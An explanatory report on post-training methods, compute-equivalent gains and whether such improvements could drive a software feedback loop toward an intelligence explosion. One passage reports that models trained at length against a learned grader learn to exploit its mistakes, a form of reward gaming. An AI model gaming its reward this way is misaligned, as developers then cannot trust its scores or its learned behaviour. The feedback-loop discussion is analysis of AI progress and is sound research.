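# AI improvements that need no new pretraining, and whether they could drive a software feedback loop

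## Which improvements to an AI model avoid a new pretraining run?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set those weights in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes months in large data centres at the leading companies. Later stages are shorter, and developers can repeat them, or rewrite the software around the model, without repeating pretraining. Reinforcement learning, better training tasks and longer thinking can all improve a model in this way. These improvements attract attention because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and they could make and reuse such changes sooner than ones that require new pretraining.

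### From pretraining to a working agent

During pretraining, a training program runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is the base model. It imitates text fluently but answers questions unreliably, because it was trained to predict likely text rather than to be useful.

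Post-training turns a pretrained model, which imitates text, into a product. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, uses the term for everything developers do to a model after the first pass over the pretraining text. The term came out of OpenAI and reached the public with GPT-4 in 2023, according to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has published every training stage of its Olmo 3 models. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), they used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, less than one per cent as much.

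Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. In reinforcement learning, the model produces most of its own training text by attempting tasks, so even a small set of tasks can use a lot of compute.

A trained model maps text to text and keeps no memory between requests. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair consisting of the model's weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Either can change while the other stays fixed.

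### What a developer can change afterwards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on worked examples. An early case is Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt at each, and 37.7% after further training on correct, self-contained functions.

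Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of example answers. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had people compare outputs, trained a second model to predict their choices, and then trained the language model to produce outputs the second model scored highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of human judges when answers can be checked automatically. The model attempts a task many times, the program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, around this method. It also trained a related experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without worked examples.

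Reinforcement learning (RL) uses an environment made up of tasks, tools for attempting them and a grader. Building a better environment can improve a model even if the training algorithm stays the same. Environments differ widely in how much work their tasks take. Lambert shows figures from a Microsoft AI training run in which a mathematics or science problem took a median of 7 minutes and a single turn, while a software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns of tool use.

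Models can also supply the training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning their base model on synthetic examples that contain long written-out reasoning. A closely related method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. In 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash popularised a version in which developers train several specialist models, each in its own field, then distil them all into a single model.

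The remaining two kinds of improvement leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can edit the scaffold, for example by giving the model a web browser or chaining several copies into one agent (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). A developer can also use more inference-time compute, which is the computing done while the model works on a request. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored higher on a mathematics competition the more compute it used for thinking.

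A new tool remains available for later tasks, whereas longer thinking about one problem improves only the answer to that problem, unless someone saves the result in the scaffold's memory or trains the model on it.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The simplest way to spend inference-time compute is to let the model try again. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

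pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving in a single attempt. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success on the second problem to 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. On the third, that chance is 5% after ten attempts and 39% after a hundred.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. With Codex's average success rate of 28.8%, it predicts that a hundred attempts would solve almost every problem, but the measured figure was 70.2%, because Codex almost never succeeds on some problems. Even for a single problem, p has to be estimated from a limited number of trials, and using the observed success rate in the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the n include at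 least one of them: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases within one submission as separate attempts, which makes the formula meaningless.

A high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. With 100 samples per problem from the further-trained Codex, using unit tests (small programs that check a function's output) to choose among them gave a correct answer for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average probability under the model gave a correct answer for 44.5%. Checks like unit tests can also serve as a verifiable reward, which is one reason reinforcement learning has progressed furthest in programming and mathematics.

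### The software feedback loop

All of this counts as software in the sense that Eth and Davidson use: nearly everything about AI apart from the chips. If AI systems do the research, their improvements can feed back into them. With a fixed stock of chips, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. AI systems working as researchers propose a change to AI software and write the code for it.
2. They test the change in experiments on the available chips, and drop it if it fails.
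3. The developer puts a successful change into use, at once if it is a new prompt or tool, after a training run if it alters the weights.
4. The improved system takes over the research, so the next turn starts with a better researcher, or a cheaper one.

If each turn comes faster than the one before, the loop becomes a software intelligence explosion.

Something like a software feedback loop already exists, with people still involved. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

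The third step largely determines the pace, and its length varies by a factor of hundreds or more between kinds of improvement. Olmo 3's post-training falls in the middle of the range. Its developers ran supervised fine-tuning for 36 hours and reinforcement learning for about five days, then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1. GPT-4's training is at the top of the range. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that SemiAnalysis put it at 90 to 100 days, based on leaked data.

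| Change | Length of one round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or scaffold edit | minutes to hours | new instructions for an agent, then a rerun of its test tasks |
| Fine-tuning run | hours to days | Olmo 3 (32 billion weights): 36 hours |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | weeks | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights): 21 days on top of the first five |
| Pretraining | about three months | GPT-4: 90 to 100 days |

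Suppose each pretraining run and each two-day round of fine-tuning made AI researchers 5% more productive. In 90 days, one pretraining run would raise their productivity by 5%, while 45 rounds of fine-tuning would compound to make them about nine times as productive. Assuming equal gains favors fine-tuning, because a pretraining run probably brings a larger gain than any one fine-tuning round, and the last rounds may have much less left to improve than the first.

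The times in the table also leave out preparation and testing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what precedes a final run: experiments at several scales, synthetic data generation, and training whole models that are never released. Developers must also test scaffold edits, and a test on software tasks like Microsoft's takes an hour and a half, however quick the edit was.

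The three-month length of a training run can also change. Epoch AI, a research group, found that training times for frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. However, Eth and Davidson expect developers in a fast feedback loop to shorten their runs, because a model that took months to train would soon be outdated. Developers could use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten the run and the rest to train a more capable model, though progress would then accelerate more slowly than if they put the whole gain into capability. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats better prompting, better tool use and more efficient inference as changes that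 avoid retraining entirely, and fine-tuning as perhaps another.

### Borderline cases

Continued pretraining trains a finished base model further on next-token prediction, usually with text from one field. Codex began this way, when Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3 models for 100 billion tokens on Python code from GitHub. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result than training from scratch, though training converged faster. With that much additional training, the base model may do little more than speed up convergence.

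Midtraining is harder to classify. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code or mathematics, with general data. Continued pretraining is then the extreme case with no general data. In the paper's experiments, small models trained on the mixture did better in the target field and retained more of their earlier training than those trained on specialised data alone. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of making the base model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Zanette, 2026) shows that one algorithm can carry out every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the stages differ only in which data they use and when.

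Efficiency gains such as quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, don't make a model more capable on any single task, but they let a developer run more copies on the same chips. If a feedback loop depends on the amount of research done, having more copies do research can matter as much as making each copy more capable.

In this report, an improvement avoids a new pretraining run if the developer keeps the existing base model and builds on it. Quantization qualifies, as do continued pretraining and extra midtraining on a finished base model, even when they are expensive. Midtraining done to produce a new base model does not qualify. Neither does a more efficient pretraining algorithm, which helps only in the next pretraining run, or distillation into a student model that must first be pretrained.

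The rule is hard to apply from outside a company. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning use base models whose developers have not disclosed the pretraining or midtraining data. If test questions were in that data, an experimenter can credit reinforcement learning with a skill that the model already had.

### What remains to find out

Researchers often express the size of gains that need no new pretraining run as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Epoch AI still lists the rate of progress in post-training among the big open problems in the study of AI software.

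These improvements may compound, with each one making the next larger or quicker, or they may merely add up. Wen (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that running an optimiser many times is not enough to show compounding, because the system must also get better at improving. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that friction must not cancel out the gains. It is also unclear whether such improvements could sustain a feedback loop alone, on a base model that never changes. Developers continue to replace their base models, and Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the replacements are still getting better, based on OpenAI's measurements of how well its successive base models predict unseen code.

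## How do these gains compare with the gains from more pretraining?

To compare these gains with those from pretraining, researchers estimate how much extra pretraining would have raised a model's score by the same amount. This also lets them compare improvements measured on different tests, such as a search tool that may add ten points on a quiz and better fine-tuning data that may add eight points on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic survey of this kind. Most of the changes it examined raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would have, at least on the benchmarks where their developers had tested them.

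### Calculating the gain

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, on a benchmark.
2. Give the model the enhancement and measure its performance again, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

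Suppose a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations answers 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and 50% with a search tool. If a model without the tool would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to reach 50%, the tool has a CEG of 5.

Because nobody trains a large model just to find C′, Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG indirectly. When a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger model without it, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on questions about facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's CEG on those questions was more than 20.

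For another improvement, they interpolated from the effect of more pretraining. One team had trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions, on people's judgements of every step in a solution instead of only on whether the final answer was right. This raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 8 points. About 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

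### The 2023 survey

The survey covered fourteen enhancements in five classes: tools, prompting (changing the text the model receives), scaffolding, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one), and better data for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments. Most CEGs were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some enhancements made the model far more expensive to use.

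| Enhancement | CEG | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (prompting): the model reasons step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 times higher |
| LATS (scaffolding): an agent searches a tree of possible actions | over 10 on programming problems | none | about 80 times higher |
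| Minerva (data): Google's PaLM model, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on harder mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

LATS needs no training, but it tries five actions at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each action. That makes up to 80 calls where a plain model needs one. Someone who wants the answer to a single difficult question may not mind the extra calls. They matter much more in a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips, because the same chips could run as few as one eightieth as many attempts.

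The low figures for training compute come from when post-training was a short final stage. It has since grown to take up more than half of the leading companies' compute.

### Reasoning models

The survey came out nine months before o1, the first of the reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute would have given the same gains as this training. They fitted a sigmoid to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, flat where a benchmark is too hard or too easy and steep in between. They used the curve to find the pretraining compute that would match a reasoning model's score, then divided it by the compute of the model that OpenAI had probably started from.

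On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at its high setting had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, and Ho and Berg's central estimate was 10. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. On these benchmarks, reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models.

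To separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer thinking, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, since Anthropic had described it as an upgraded version of that model. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so in a tenfold gain split equally, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2. However, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

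Reasoning models did little better than others on some benchmarks, such as GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg saw essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. They suspect that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but there are exceptions, such as the improvement on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers.

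In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model, which allows a broader check of the tenfold figure. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated that capability rises by 0.168 each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, scores 2.28. That gap of 0.51 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.51/0.168), or about 21. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long thinking gives about 4. Tenfold falls between these two estimates, but the uncertainty is large. Depending on which Llama generation is used to convert capability into compute, o1's gain could be equivalent to anywhere from 13 to 70 times more compute.

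In a September 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues argue that OpenAI probably spent less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09.

### Where the measure misleads

A high CEG can mean that the enhancement is good or that extra pretraining did little to improve scores on that benchmark. For example, chain of thought's CEG of 9 on grade-school mathematics comes from PaLM, whose 62-billion-weight version did better with chain of thought than the 540-billion-weight version did without it. Google had trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the larger model, so it was weaker than it could have been with the same compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic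 models that probably made better use of their compute, chain of thought had a CEG of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Those seven were also less mathematical, which accounts for some of the drop.

On the eighth benchmark, Aqua, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a CEG of 0.05, which would mean that it had made the model far worse. This CEG was meaningless because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted curve sloped downwards.

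The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. Fitting a simple curve to PaLM's scores, Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva's fine-tuning had a CEG of 1,700 on one set of mathematics problems and 5 on another, though they distrusted the higher number. InstructGPT had a CEG above 3,900 at following instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to do, but showed no gain on many other language tasks. Toolformer's translation did not improve, even though its tools included a translator. More pretraining tends to improve performance across tasks, so a method with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark usually improves a model less overall than five times the pretraining would.

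"More than 20" is a lower bound for one benchmark, but it may be less cautious than it sounds. The enhancement's inventors had usually chosen the benchmark, and where several pairs of models were available, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. The baseline can also be uncertain. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos found four published scores for GPT-4 on OpenAI's programming benchmark HumanEval, ranging from 67% to 87%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% with LATS, so whether it beat GPT-4, and therefore whether LATS had a CEG above 10, depends on which GPT-4 score one uses.

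Benchmark questions that leak into the training data distort the measure further, because converting scores into compute magnifies the error. On the mathematics benchmark where 20 points corresponded to a factor of 200 in compute, four points from leaked answers would nearly triple the CEG.

CEG also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Chain of thought makes an answer up to ten times longer, while each token from the 540-billion-weight PaLM takes roughly nine times as much compute to generate as one from the 62-billion-weight version. The smaller model with chain of thought and the larger one without it therefore use about the same compute per answer, so the only saving is in pretraining. That saving still helps an AI company short of chips, but it doesn't allow the company to run more AI researchers.

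Finally, a CEG holds only at the scale where it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain from a new training method as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. Some enhancements have no CEG at any scale. For example, no amount of pretraining lets a model without internet access book a flight, so there is no C′ from which to calculate a CEG.

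### Combining several enhancements

Developers usually combine several enhancements, so estimating the total gain requires a way to combine their CEGs. Lifland and colleagues faced this problem when forecasting, for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, how much enhancements would improve a leaked or openly released model. They lowered published CEGs to suit an average task, often by guesswork. Their totals by late 2023 were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Simply multiplying these would give a combined CEG of about 860 million.

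To avoid such a total, they counted the largest gain in full and discounted the others progressively. With the five gains sorted from largest to smallest as C0 to C4, and a constant M set at 0.6, their formula is

total CEG = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

It gives about 46,000 for the same five totals. The total grew about tenfold a year over the years they covered. That rate depends heavily on M, which they chose largely by intuition. Growth is about fourfold a year if M is 0.3 and about fortyfold if M is 0.8. They also let spending on inference rise over time, so some of the growth comes from using more compute rather than better methods.

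Even the discounted total is hard to believe. Lifland and colleagues themselves doubt that any set of enhancements could make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they infer that the CEG for competitive programming is below 10,000.

The little direct evidence on how enhancements combine is mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, Lifland and colleagues estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. They estimated about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the 1,600 expected if the gains fully multiplied. But they estimated how scores rise with compute from only two models, and most of these figures are far larger than the difference in compute between those models.

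The results in programming are less encouraging. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion weights. Together they raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but the score fell slightly after three of the six additions. Davidson and colleagues, who collected these results, expect diminishing returns when several enhancements target the same task. Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the measure and recommended that later work mostly track raw performance and test combinations on a fixed base model.

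### Yearly rates of progress

Researchers measure overall progress in AI software by how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For pretraining alone, the usual estimate is about threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers that covered 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

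Estimates that include post-training are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis tracks the lowest training compute of any model to have reached that level so far and measures how fast it falls. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, which had come out seven and a half months earlier, while using about a tenth of the training compute.

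These figures don't contradict the older one, because they measure how much compute it takes to match a capability that another model already has. A developer that is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, and the estimate doesn't count the compute that went into the leading model. The compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so gains from post-training appear to need almost no compute. The estimate also ignores inference compute, although newer models use much more of it per answer. A company at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the best model would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

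The method is also unstable. At one capability level it gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and his forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

Ho and colleagues estimated progress at the frontier instead. They used the Llama models to work out how much of each frontier model's capability came from its training compute, and attributed the rest to better software. They left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the teacher's. The software part rose by 0.297 a year on their scale, which is equivalent to needing about six times less compute each year for the same capability (exp(0.297/0.168)). Total frontier capability rose by 0.55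 a year, so by this estimate slightly more than half of the progress would have happened with no growth in training compute. But some of that came from better pretraining methods, which need a new pretraining run.

The most recent overall figure is Anson Ho's own best guess of tenfold a year for all training combined, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He couldn't fit a trend because developers publish too little about their post-training compute. For post-training alone, he found little more than an informal figure of threefold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

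| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI researchers, 2024 | pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Lifland and colleagues | enhancements to an existing model | 10× | 4× to 40×, depending on M |
| Ho and colleagues | frontier models, without distillation | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | catching up with an earlier capability level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the year ahead |
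| Anson Ho at Epoch AI, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Newer work measures capability without converting it into compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. It found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That pace seems to have continued. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, so 14 points a year would put the best score at about 165 two years later, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026.

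The timing of the acceleration fits reasoning models less well in Ho and colleagues' data, where progress almost doubled in speed from April 2024, five months before o1. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Post-training can't account for the whole difference between 14 points and 6 either, because developers were also replacing the base models.

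## How does reinforcement learning improve a model that is already pretrained?

Reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind o1 and later reasoning models, reinforces a model's own successful attempts at a problem, so nobody has to show it how to solve the problem. But the model has to succeed at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether this limits RL to abilities the base model already has. If it does, a feedback loop that relied on RL alone would eventually need a new base model.

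### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which its researchers had proposed in 2024. As the company describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program grades each answer, for example with a reward of 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if it isn't.
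3. The training software calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

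Suppose a model answers a question 8 times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. A right answer's advantage would be +2.65 if it were the only one of the eight, and +0.38 if seven were right. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one.

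The update in step 4 changes the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

averaged over many questions. Here ρ_i is the probability that the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that answer. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts because developers make several updates from one batch of answers. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates.

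The clip function holds ρ_i between two limits so that one batch can't change the model too much. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) sets the upper limit at 1.4, so once a right answer has become 40% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the formula's value. The last term, weighted by β, is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model π_ref, usually an earlier version of the same model.

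An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward, then compares each answer's actual reward with the prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction, which saves the memory and computing the second model would need.

In the common version of GRPO, which Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out in *Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution*, every token in an answer has the same advantage. If a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces the mistake too. It takes many attempts for training to favor the steps that tend to lead to success. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one was correct.

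### Why the base model's success rate matters

When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when every answer is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

as Zhang, Hu and colleagues show in *AutoScaffold* (2026). For groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, this gives:

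| Success rate on one attempt | Chance that a group of 16 is useful for training |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of the groups are wasted. At 0.01%, a developer would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one right answer. Progress speeds up once it starts, because raising the success rate from 1% to 10% makes useful groups more than five times as common. Practice on easier questions can also help with harder ones, since the model uses the same weights for all of them. Later in training, the model may begin to find right answers to questions that gave no signal at the start.

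Developers deal with questions that are too hard in several ways. NVIDIA dropped questions that the model always or never solved, which saves compute, but the model doesn't learn to solve the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues had a second model read the first model's failed attempts and write hints into the training prompts. Even without hints during testing, the trained model's success rate on tasks in a simulated household was 7.2 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with ordinary RL. The hints need to be the right strength, because a hint that makes every attempt succeed returns the advantages to zero.

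### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the clearest public test of what reinforcement learning can do on its own. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. A later version of the paper on R1-Zero appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

DeepSeek prompted the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for following this format. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model as the grader because it had found that, in long runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

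On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final single-attempt score as 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first published.

DeepSeek had also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. Comparing the two shows where RL helped:

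| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

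R1-Zero was far better at the kinds of problem it had practised and much worse at following instructions. The only instruction-following it had been rewarded for was using the correct format. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took too long to grade, and this limited training probably explains the small gain there. To make R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a second round of RL, which raised the instruction-following score to 83.3%.

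As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers, checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of these behaviors. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back over its algebra. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly during training.

These behaviours may not have come from RL alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had already seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning. To check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 7.9%. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the overall gain either,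 since the finished R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

The Qwen experiment also casts doubt on DeepSeek's conclusion that RL needs a large base model. DeepSeek concluded this after early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. But Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the smaller of those two models, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successful replications with as few as 1.5 billion weights, though the smallest started from a model that had already learned from R1's outputs. A base model's size probably matters mainly because it affects how often the model gets the training questions right, and a small model specialised in mathematics can get enough mathematics questions right.

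### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which RL can unlock. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the same view by pointing to how little data RL needs. Developers had used up to 14 million worked examples to teach models mathematics, and RL on a few thousand questions then produced much better results. So few questions could hardly teach mathematics from nothing, which suggests that the ability must have been there already. But the number of questions understates how much the model practises, since R1-Zero learned from millions of its own answers.

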